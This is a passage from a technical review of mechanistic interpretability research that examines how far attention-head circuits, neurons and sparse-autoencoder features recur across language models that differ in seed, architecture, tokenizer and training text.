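The clearest circuit was in Qwen2.5-3B. Its two top heads, 24.5 and 24.7, both receive information from head 20.12. Head 24.5 contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and head 24.7 to one that promotes "No". Bhardia and colleagues projected the residual stream onto the two directions in which it varied most. The "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed together before layer 24 and formed separate groups after it. Adding a multiple of either head's main output direction shifted the model's answer and often reversed it.

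The other Qwen models had a similar structure. In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, however, the two kinds of prompt had separated before the layer with the top head. In Llama 3 they separated by layer 13, while the top head was in layer 15. In Gemma 2 they began to separate around layer 18, and the top head was in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues concluded that the heads in these models pass on and amplify an existing signal, and that the computation is spread over many components.

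The patching scores support this conclusion for Gemma 2, where no head stands out, but not for Llama 3, whose top head scored 2.6 times as high as the next one, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama 3 differs instead in how early the signal appears, though the evidence for that is also limited. A projection onto the two directions of greatest variation can miss a small but decisive signal, so the answer may be present in the Qwen models earlier than the plots suggest.

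The tokenizer could explain part of the difference. The first digits of the two numbers were six tokens apart in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2, but only four apart in Llama 3. Llama 3 evidently uses two tokens for a four-digit number, while the others use four. A model that receives several digits as one token can compare them in a single step, so it would probably need a different circuit. This wouldn't explain Gemma 2, though, since it uses as many tokens per number as Qwen2.5-7B.

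The agreement among the Qwen models is evidence against the idea that circuits form purely by chance. If chance alone decided where the greater-than signal formed, four models of different sizes and from two generations should not have looked so alike. Something they share, perhaps their architecture, training recipe or training text, seems to have shaped the circuit.

### When a circuit can't be localised

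Bhardia and colleagues did not trace the connections between heads in Llama 3 or Gemma 2 because they had no clear set of heads to start from. They acknowledge that a greater-than circuit might exist in these models in a highly distributed form, but maintain that their finding against universality still holds. This conclusion is too strong, because they have good evidence that the implementations differ but have not shown that Gemma 2 follows different steps from Qwen.

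Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, provide a direct counterexample to the inference from a spread-out circuit to a different algorithm. They trained networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer on addition modulo 31. To measure how many neurons in the first of these layers were really in use, they calculated

$N_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$

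where $a_j$ is the overall size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights. If all 256 neurons have equally strong outgoing weights, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 256, and if only one neuron has any, it is 1.

Under ordinary training, $N_{\text{eff}}$ was about 154. Sager and colleagues rescaled the learning signal to be the same size for every neuron in the layer, without changing its direction. This raised $N_{\text{eff}}$ to about 254. In layers of 2,048 neurons, it raised $N_{\text{eff}}$ from 332 to 2,046. The networks still used the same algorithm, placing the numbers on circles and adding angles. But the spread-out circuits were more robust when neurons were deleted at random, while the concentrated ones adapted to subtraction about twice as fast.

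A search for circuits can also produce different results from the same model, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found when it repeated its extraction with tokens of similar frequency. A better way to compare Gemma 2 with Qwen would be to take one step of the proposed algorithm, such as finding which number has the larger first digit, and swap the result of that step between two prompts inside each model. If both models changed their answers as predicted, they would share that step, however many heads carried it out.

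Defenders of the third view can fairly reply that both sides bear a burden of proof. Not finding a localised circuit in Gemma 2 doesn't show that it shares Qwen's algorithm either.

### Attention design and the size of circuits

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of a model's attention largely determines how concentrated its circuits are. The Pythia models use standard attention, while the Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values.

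Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to cut performance by 80% on three tasks. The factual-recall figures below are for facts that all three models in a family recalled correctly.

| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
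| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The induction figure for Pythia-160M means little, because the model did worse than chance before Venkatesh ablated anything. The factual-recall figure for the smallest Qwen model is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as eight elsewhere.

The two families' counts are not directly comparable, because removing one set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 disables all six or seven heads that share it. On IOI, one ablation in Qwen therefore disables more heads than the two to five that had to be disabled in Pythia. On the induction task, six ablations could disable as many as 42 heads in the largest Qwen model, compared with 28 in the largest Pythia model. Factual recall is the only task where the difference between the families is clearly too large for this sharing to explain.

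Even there, it isn't clear that the ablation removed a circuit for recalling facts. In the two larger Qwen models, the most damaging heads to ablate for both IOI and factual recall belong to the same group in layer 0, the first layer. Everything after that layer depends on its output, so disabling a large part of it might damage almost anything the model does. Ablating the top group in Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced its accuracy on facts by 97%. On IOI it changed the logit difference from 1.37 to −1.03, which means the model now gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. A generally impaired model could also do this simply because the wrong name occurs twice, so the result doesn't establish that the ablation damaged a circuit specific to names.

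As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle of the model, which did no harm. This shows that the layer-0 group is important, but not what it is important for. A better control would measure how well the model predicts unrelated text after the layer-0 group is ablated. If those predictions also collapsed, the table would only show how many heads must be removed to break the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which covers Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, gives some reason to expect this, since it concludes that circuits made of whole components are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task.

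Venkatesh notes that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models with and without grouped-query attention. The prompts also differed, with Pythia completing sentences about facts and Qwen answering questions. Venkatesh considers attention the simplest explanation, but differences in training text could just as well have contributed to these results.

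### A two-head circuit for indirect object identification

GPT-2 small developed its 26-head IOI circuit while learning to predict all kinds of web text. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) studied the circuits that form in models trained only on IOI. Adhikari reduced the sentences to sequences such as "John Mary John", followed by a marker. The model then had to answer "Mary". With six possible names, there are only 60 such sequences. The models had no MLP layers and had eight-dimensional residual streams.

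A one-layer model with a single head failed. It split its probability evenly between the two names. With two heads, it answered every sequence correctly. The first head attended to both of the opening names and promoted them equally. The second promoted the right name and lowered the repeated one. Adding their outputs gives, roughly,

$(\text{Mary} + \text{John}) + (\text{Mary} - \text{John}) = 2 \times \text{Mary}$

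These two heads work side by side in one layer, unlike the chain of heads in GPT-2 small. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head in each. It performed about as well, but its second head used the output of the first, so the architecture affected the circuit even on this tiny task. Exactly how is less clear, because the first version of the paper attributed the link between the layers mainly to queries and values, while the published version, Adhikari (2026), attributes it mainly to queries and keys.

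Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex than a task requires because the same components have to serve many tasks. This is plausible. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, for example, uses induction heads that the model would need anyway to copy phrases. Training may find a circuit that reuses these heads more easily than a separate two-head circuit, even if the one that reuses them has more parts.

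However, the experiment changes much more than the breadth of training. The third name in Adhikari's sequences is always the repeated one, so the model can add the first two names and subtract the third without detecting a repetition. In ordinary sentences, the repeated name can appear in many places. Every training batch also contained all 60 sequences, which left none for testing whether the model had learned a general rule. The contrast between two heads and 26 also depends partly on how one counts the heads, since the refits of GPT-2 small produced much smaller sets of IOI heads.

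If broad training enlarges circuits, a model trained on children's stories should need fewer heads for IOI than a web-text model of the same size and skill. The difference might be small, though, because the story model still has to learn to predict dialogue, plots and grammar. Its training is much more like GPT-2's than like training on 60 sequences of names.

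## How circuits vary when the training text is held fixed

Judging the effect of training text requires knowing how much models differ when the text stays the same. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* treats a new random seed as the smallest possible change, so the similarity between models that differ only in seed is a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect between models that differ in more ways.

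Even the predictions of refits differ. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the disagreement at each token by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \dfrac{p(x)}{q(x)}$

where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities that two refits give to token $x$. It is 0 if the two agree completely. At the start of training, the refits agreed because they all spread their probability almost evenly. They then became sharply more alike, sharply less alike, and finally, slowly, more alike again. Larger models went through this last phase faster, and the smaller ones never reached it.

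Story models are usually small, so their refits may disagree more than those of a large web-text model, though simpler text could offset this. Refits converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens and content words. IOI depends on names, on which refits will probably agree less.

### Attention heads in refits

Bali and colleagues trained about 1,200 models to find out how far attention heads recur across training runs. They trained 24 configurations with two, four or eight layers 50 times each, and two versions of GPT-2 small five times each. They scored each head's stability on 100 prompts by comparing it with its best match in the same layer of the other runs of that configuration.

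In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the output. Across the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. In GPT-2 small, this range includes the induction heads and S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit. Those heads may therefore be among the hardest to match, although Bali and colleagues did not sort heads by role.

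Letting a head match any layer of the other refit raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, but middle-layer heads often had theirs in a neighbouring layer. So if a role sits one layer higher in a story model than in a web-text model, that is not evidence that the text caused the difference.

The measure may cause part of the dip in the middle layers. Bali and colleagues also compared the heads within each layer of a single model and found that early and late heads resembled others in their layer, while middle heads were more distinctive. If all the heads in a layer attend to much the same places, a head will closely match whichever head it is paired with in another refit. A high score in the first layer may then show only that its heads are interchangeable. Subtracting the similarity between heads in the same layer of a single model would help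 correct for this.

The gap between the most and least stable layers was also wider in deeper models. TinyStories-33M is much shallower than GPT-2 small, so refits of it would probably underestimate how much GPT-2 small varies between seeds. A fair comparison of the two therefore needs refits of both.

#### The training recipe

Unlike refits, two published models often differ in their training recipe. Bali and colleagues trained every configuration with two optimisers, Adam and AdamW. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP layers, but had little effect in shallow models with MLP layers. It barely changed how well the models predicted text.

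They tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in every model with at least four layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96, and each value was calculated from only 4 to 12 layers. AdamW did keep the heads' outputs smaller, as this explanation predicts. Whatever the mechanism, the choice of optimiser can affect how reproducible a model's heads are while hardly changing its predictions. If a web-text model and a story model were trained with different optimisers, a mismatch between their heads might be due to the optimisers rather than the text.

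#### Which heads matter

Bali and colleagues tested how important the unstable heads are by ablating each head and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. They concluded that the deeper the layer, the more important its unstable heads are relative to its other heads. If so, some of the heads that matter most are also the least likely to have a counterpart in a refit.

The evidence is fairly weak. The correlations within layers were small and noisy, and each covered only the 8 to 16 heads of one layer in one refit. Bali and colleagues are more careful in their summary for general readers, where they limit the finding to "some deeper layers".

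#### The residual stream

The residual stream varied less across refits than the attention heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues compared the residual stream using CKA and found consistently higher scores than for the heads, with either optimiser. This makes sense if different sets of heads can add up to much the same result, as the weak form of universality would suggest. But they scored the heads by the cosine similarity of attention patterns, and unrelated models would not get the same score on both measures. The size of the difference therefore means little unless we know how far each score is above the score for unrelated models.

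The study used two corpora but did not compare them. The models with up to eight layers were trained on 2 billion tokens of C4, and GPT-2 small was trained on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText. Depth, corpus, amount of text and tokenizer all changed together, so a difference in head stability between GPT-2 small and a smaller model can't be attributed to any one of them. At most, the results suggest that the dip in the middle layers is not specific to one corpus.

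### When and where previous-token heads form

A head can be hard to match by position and still appear on schedule. Trott studied previous-token heads, which supply induction heads with information, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models read ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For every head $h$, Trott calculated

$R_h = \dfrac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$

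where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention that the head pays from token $i$ to the token before it and $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head that always looked one step back would score 1.

In every seed, the highest score in the model began to climb at around the 1,000th training step, after about 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all the seeds of all four sizes accounted for 95% of the variation. The trajectories of two seeds had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes. The shared timing of the rise is stronger evidence of similarity than these correlations, since any two curves that start low and rise will correlate strongly.

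The heads were less consistent in where they formed. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, the heads tended only loosely towards the middle layers.

Trott also found that previous-token attention started slightly earlier in larger models, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. So if a small story model developed previous-token heads later than a large web-text model, the difference in size could be the reason.

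The study measured where heads attend but not how they affect the model's output. Trott notes that a head must attend to the previous token to play the role, but that attending there doesn't prove it does. Some of these heads may contribute nothing to an induction circuit, and ablating them could show which.

The course of development can also vary between seeds, even when the resulting structure is similar. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a small model's responses to different patterns of tokens become organised during training. The large-scale structure of the map was very similar across four seeds, including a feature called the "spacing fin". In two of the seeds, the fin formed partly from tokens that split off from the main body, but in the other two it did not.

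### Universal neurons

Neurons gave the first detailed picture of how little may survive a change of seed. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five refits each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and did the same with Pythia-160M, on 100 million tokens from the Pile. For each neuron in one refit, the study looked for the neuron in another refit whose activity correlated with it most strongly. A best match out of tens of thousands of candidates will look fairly good by luck, so the study subtracted a baseline:

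$\varrho_i = \dfrac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{\,m} \right)$

Here $M$ is the set of other refits, $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of refit $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{\,m}$ is the same correlation after replacing that refit's neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in their layer. A neuron was counted as universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5. Only 4.2% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 small, 1.2% in GPT-2 medium and 1.3% in Pythia-160M.

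The few neurons that passed were mostly easy to interpret. The most common type responded to a particular word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a neuron that responded to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens beginning with it. Other neurons responded to the previous token, the position in the text or a grammatical feature.

One universal neuron responded to medical writing, and many others responded to text in languages other than English. A neuron for medical writing would not help a model trained only on children's stories predict its training text. So some components should disappear when the training text changes, even among those most likely to recur across seeds.

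The arrangement of neuron types across layers was more consistent than the individual neurons. In all five training runs of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a coherent set of tokens, such as years, became common after the middle layer. In the last layers, neurons that suppress such sets were more common. Five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern, although they were trained on a different corpus. The study concluded that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

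Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked five training runs of GPT-2 small. The share of universal neurons grew from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% at three quarters, and more than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

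They also found that ablating all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 small hardly needs about 94% of its MLP neurons. If the result holds up, low universality would matter much less than it seems, because refits would share the neurons that most affect their predictions. But the result is surprising and comes from a small study that used 5 million tokens, so it needs replication.

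### Matching features between architectures

Neurons are no help when two architectures have different parts. Mamba, for example, has no MLP layers. Wang and colleagues write the running state that it uses instead of attention as

$h_i = F_a(c_i) \circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$

where $h_i$ is the state after token $i$, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. $F_a$ determines how much of the old state to keep, and $F_b$ what to add. The input $c_i$ comes from a short convolution, which blends the current token with the three before it. Information can therefore pass between tokens in two ways, over a few positions through the convolution and over longer distances through the state.

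Wang and colleagues compared the neurons of Pythia-160M with their nearest equivalents in Mamba and found almost no similarity. Features from sparse autoencoders matched far better. On a million tokens of OpenWebText, more than 30% of the Pythia features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. The comparison used one autoencoder for each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, and each autoencoder had 24,576 features.

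On average, the correlations fell 0.26 short of a perfect match. A gap of 0.19 appeared even between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Training Pythia with a new seed added 0.05, and changing the architecture added another 0.02.

The true effect of changing the architecture may be somewhat larger. The search through Mamba covered 24 layers of features and the search through the other Pythia model only 12, so there were twice as many chances to find a good match in Mamba. The results also varied between features. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the match in Mamba was about as good as the match in the refit, but for 90% of them the difference ranged from −0.22 to 0.14.

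Matched features also tended to be at the same relative depth. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its counterpart around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RWKV, another architecture that carries a running state, and reached the same conclusions.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the features for complexity. Complex features matched less well than simple ones in both Mamba and the Pythia refit. A poor match for a complex feature in a story model would therefore be weak evidence that the training text had an effect.

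#### How much the autoencoder contributes

The autoencoder alone can account for much larger differences than Wang and colleagues found. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The autoencoders shared just 30% of their features. Autoencoders that encourage sparsity with a penalty, as Wang and colleagues' did, were more stable across seeds than those that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

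A more recent comparison did not use such controls. Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched features of Mamba-130m with those of Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features aligned with a Pythia feature, and take this as preliminary support for universality.

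The number is weak evidence that the two models have similar features. A pair of features counts as aligned if the Jaccard overlap between the tokens on which they are active is above 0.35, and the best overlap for any feature was only 0.41. Two unrelated features, each active on half of all tokens, would overlap by about 0.33 by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they derived their thresholds from the scores themselves and had no baseline from random pairs. They also had no refit to compare with, and their Pythia autoencoder had nearly three times as many features as their Mamba one. The study therefore can't show whether the two models are unusually alike.

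#### Crosscoders

One way around the disagreement between separate autoencoders is to train a single one on both models. This is called a crosscoder. It learns one set of features, whose activity $f_i(x)$ on an input $x$ has to reconstruct the activations of model A and model B at once:

$\hat{x}^{A} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, W_i^{A} \qquad \hat{x}^{B} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, W_i^{B}$

Each feature has a separate direction in each model, $W_i^{A}$ and $W_i^{B}$. If one of these is close to zero, only the other model has the feature.

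Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders to compare models of different architectures. They found features that appeared in only one of the two models being compared, including alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B and a mechanism for refusing copyright requests in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies the method to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

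The models that Jiralerspong and Bricken compared differ in both training data and architecture, so their results can't show which one produced the political features, though these look more like products of the data. A crosscoder trained on two training runs of one model, with the same data and architecture, would show how many "unique" features appear without a difference in either.

### Copying and recall without attention

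Features that match can still belong to different circuits. Wang and colleagues therefore traced induction in Mamba using path patching. In the earlier example, the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D" should continue with "urs". A transformer records at "urs" that the token before it was "D". Mamba does something similar one position later:

1. At "ley", the short convolution in layer 17 blends in the two tokens before it, "D" and "urs".
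2. The layer writes this pair into its running state.
3. At the second "D", the model uses the state to retrieve "urs".

Patching the state in layer 17 reduced the correct token's logit the most. Patching layer 20 had a weaker effect, and patching most other layers had almost none. Within layer 17, only the input at the position after "urs" mattered much, and it depended on both "D" and "urs".

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures use the same algorithm. This is loosely accurate, but the architectures store the pair in different places. In a preliminary look at IOI, the researchers saw the same one-position delay and could not explain it. They also did not measure how similar the circuits are, so their result can't be compared numerically with the similarity between refits.

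#### The same data, different mechanisms

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, held the data fixed more strictly by training small models of several architectures on one artificial recall task. Each text lists key-value pairs and ends with one of the keys, so the right answer for "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is 3.

To find out how a model did this, they changed the earlier "C" to another key, which removed the information the model needed. They then restored the original internal values at one position, just before the second layer. If restoring the values at "3" brings back the right answer, the first layer must have stored the key there, as in induction. If restoring them at the final "C" does, the first layer has already done the whole retrieval. The table gives the probability of the right answer for the widest models.

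| Architecture | Original text | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

Based combines short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less compute, while DeltaNet, like Mamba, keeps a running state. All four models can do the task, two of them in one layer and the others in two.

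A closer look at Mamba's first layer narrowed this difference. In nine of the ten versions that had learned the task, the convolution moved the key to the position of the next key, which is "F" in the example. Arora and colleagues count this as an unusual kind of induction. Wang and colleagues found the same one-position delay in a Mamba model trained on the Pile, which includes web pages, books and code, although Arora and colleagues trained their models on lists of symbols. For this detail, the architecture seems to have mattered more than the text.

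The training text still had some influence on the circuit. When Arora and colleagues removed Mamba's short convolutions, it could no longer learn the task. They then tried a second task, in which a random grammar generated the texts and related symbols could be far apart. Mamba reached 93.4% on this task without convolutions, using two-layer induction much like a transformer's. The models were small and trained only on recall, so models trained on ordinary text might learn other solutions.

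#### Large pretrained models

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) used multiple-choice questions to look for a retrieval mechanism in full-sized models. In the transformer Llama 3.1 8B, a "gather" head condenses each answer option into its last token. A later "aggregate" head attends to these summaries and picks the letter of the correct option. In a version of the model without its later layers, disabling either head lowered accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing.

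The same two stages also appear in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention, and in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-type model. The models without attention focused less sharply on the right tokens and needed more heads. Llama kept 98% of its score with one aggregate head, Llamba kept 95% with two, and Falcon-Mamba kept 86% with four. Llamba is weak evidence of convergence because its makers trained it to imitate Llama, and its heads appeared in the same two layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba is a better test, and its heads were in layers 35 and 36 of 64, close to the relative depth of Llama's, which were in layers 16 and 17 of 32.

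Bick and colleagues say this conflicts with the finding that Mamba retrieves directly, and suggest that small models trained on artificial tasks may not represent real ones. But Arora and colleagues also found two steps in Mamba when they looked inside the layer, so the findings conflict less than they seem to.

When a model has both attention and Mamba-type layers, the attention layers seem to perform the second stage. Zamba2-7B has about six Mamba-type layers for every attention layer. Disabling nine of its attention heads lowered its multiple-choice accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9%, but its score on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%.

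Llama and Falcon-Mamba were trained on different text, so we can't be certain that architecture explains Falcon-Mamba's extra heads. It is still the most likely cause, because models like Falcon-Mamba focus less sharply. Their shared two-stage mechanism is easier to interpret, because it appeared despite the differences in architecture and training text.

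## How circuits vary with the statistics and language of the training text

The most direct studies of how training text affects circuits are of induction heads, because researchers can control how often the text repeats itself. For more complicated circuits, the best evidence comes from models that learned different languages.

### Frequency and reliability

The idea that the training data determines whether a model learns to use its context comes from work on images. In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained transformers to label images after showing them a few labelled examples. The models relied more on these examples, and less on memorised labels, when items of the same class came in bursts in the training data and when the items in a class varied more.

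Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, replaced "burstiness" with two quantities that can be measured in any text. Frequency, $P_A$, is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same passage. Reliability, $P_B$, is how often the token after a repeated token is also the one that came after it before. For a pair of tokens A and B,

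$P_A = P(A, B, \ldots, A) \qquad P_B = P(B \mid A, B, \ldots, A)$

In the ten-token passage A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens have all appeared before, so the frequency is 4/10, or 0.4. B follows A both times, and F follows E both times. The second B comes before E instead of C, and nothing follows the last F. Two of the four repeated tokens have the same continuation as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

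Ordinary text can repeat tokens often without reliably repeating the tokens that follow them. A story that keeps mentioning Lily repeats the token "Lily" many times, but "ran" may follow it in one sentence and "said" in the next. A name that the tokenizer splits, such as "D urs ley", is much more reliable, because "urs" nearly always follows "D". An induction head raises the probability of whichever token followed the current one last time, so it is useful only if the text repeats tokens often enough and the same token follows them reliably enough.

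### Sixty models on controlled text

To find out how much is enough, Aoyama and colleagues counted how often each token follows another in CC-100, a corpus of web pages, and used these counts to generate artificial passages of 64 tokens. The first half of each passage contained no repeated tokens. In the second half, they controlled the frequency and reliability.

They tried ten frequencies and six reliabilities and trained one model on each combination, which made 60 models. Each had two layers of eight heads. They then recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head in the model, the measure of induction that Olsson and colleagues used. The scores closely fitted the formula

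$\text{score} = \sigma\big(4.299\,(0.472 \ln P_A + 1.251 \ln P_B + 2.322)\big)$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score is 0.5 when the inner bracket is zero, and solving for $P_B$ gives the boundary

$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$

Above this line, the formula predicts a score of more than 0.5. The boundary is at a reliability of $0.156 \times 2.39$, or about 0.37, at a frequency of 0.1, and at about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Text with a tenth as many repeated tokens therefore needs to be about 2.4 times as reliable to reach the boundary.

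The observed results differ slightly from the curve. At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed at every reliability from 0.3 upwards but not at 0.1 or 0.2, so the change came a little below the curve's value of 0.37. The difference is minor, since a head can be recognisable as an induction head with a score below 0.5. The curve is harder to test at a frequency of 0.01, because the highest reliability in the grid, 0.9, is barely above the boundary.

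Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped. Both texts have the same number of repeated pairs, since the product of the two values is the same. Whether induction heads form seems to depend on how often copying would be right when the model has an opportunity to copy.

All 60 models had the same architecture, but some never developed a circuit that the others did. This is strong evidence that the training text can determine whether a circuit forms. The exact position of the boundary is less certain, because there was only one model at each point.

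### Does the boundary apply to real text?

Aoyama and colleagues also measured frequency and reliability in four real corpora. FineWeb and CC-100 consist of web pages, while Dolma and the Pile also include other sources. The figures below are averages over passages of 64 GPT-2 tokens. The last column shows the fitted boundary at each corpus's frequency.

| Corpus | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability at the boundary |
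|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Taken literally, this predicts that only the Pile would produce strong induction heads with such short passages, but models trained on CC-100 with a context of 64 tokens developed them. Part of the discrepancy arises because the generator imposed its frequency on only half of each passage. Correcting for this lowers the boundary for CC-100 to about 0.23, which is still more than three times CC-100's actual reliability.

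A more likely explanation is that repetition in real text is uneven. The generator gave every token the same chance of repeating, whereas some passages of real text are full of repeated names and phrases and others have none. In CC-100, the standard deviation of reliability between passages is larger than the average reliability. A model could learn to copy from the repetitive passages even if the average reliability is low. Aoyama and colleagues say it is an open question whether uniform repetition is a sensible simulation of language. The boundary is therefore good evidence that a threshold exists, but one can't use it to predict whether a particular corpus, such as a collection of children's stories, will produce induction heads.

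An experiment with real text avoids this problem. Aoyama and colleagues sorted passages from CC-100 by whether they contained any repeated pair, then varied the share of training passages with one. When that share was only 30%, no induction heads formed. At higher shares, induction heads formed, and they strengthened faster as the share increased but did not form significantly earlier.

Passage length also matters, because longer passages have more room for repetition. In CC-100, the average reliability rises from 0.07 in passages of 64 tokens to 0.14 in passages of 1,024. Models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer developed no induction heads. If a model trained on stories lacked induction heads, one would have to rule out a short context before attributing this to the stories.

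### Other properties of the text

Repetition alone was not quite enough. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues created nine kinds of fully artificial text, which differed in three properties:

- whether the current token affects which token is likely to come next;
- whether tokens fall into categories with similar continuations, as nouns and verbs do;
- whether all tokens are about equally common, follow a bell curve, or follow Zipf's law, under which a few tokens are very common and most are rare, as in natural language.

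Models were trained on each kind of text at three levels of repetition. With frequency and reliability both at 0.1, no text produced induction heads. With both at 0.9, every text in which the current token affected the next produced them. Categories and a Zipfian distribution, the other two properties of natural language tested, made a difference only near the boundary between these outcomes, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3. There, only the text with all three properties produced induction heads.

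In models trained on text with no dependence between neighbouring tokens and the highest level of repetition, no head attended strongly to the position that induction requires, yet some heads still raised the logit of the right token. Aoyama and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that such heads might reveal an alternative mechanism. If so, the statistics of the text would affect how a model copies as well as whether it does. Nobody has yet traced the circuit in these models to find out.

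#### Which part of the circuit is hard to learn

Two kinds of text can also delay the same circuit for different reasons. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on a task much like Chan and colleagues'. Each sequence showed two labeled images and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model could get the right one only from the earlier examples in the sequence.

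Singh and colleagues held parts of the computation at their correct values from the start of training and measured how quickly the model learned the rest. They concluded that three parts have to develop together: recording the previous token, matching the current token to an earlier one, and copying the answer to the output. Adding image classes made matching take longer to learn but not copying, while adding labels delayed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the whole circuit.

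Singh and colleagues suggest that larger token vocabularies could have the same effect in language models, delaying induction heads by making copying harder. Aoyama and colleagues found that tokenizers with smaller vocabularies split more words into pieces, which usually produces more repeated tokens. Both effects would favour induction in story models with small vocabularies, like those of Finke and colleagues. The tokenizer could therefore cause a difference between these models and a web-text model even if the stories themselves had no effect.

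#### What induction heads specialise in

Once induction heads have formed, the text can still affect what each one does. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer model with two induction heads, trained on the Pile. They estimated how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in each head's weights. The predictions were almost equally sensitive to the two heads on the training text as a whole, but much more sensitive to one of them on computer code. Ablating that head harmed predictions most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

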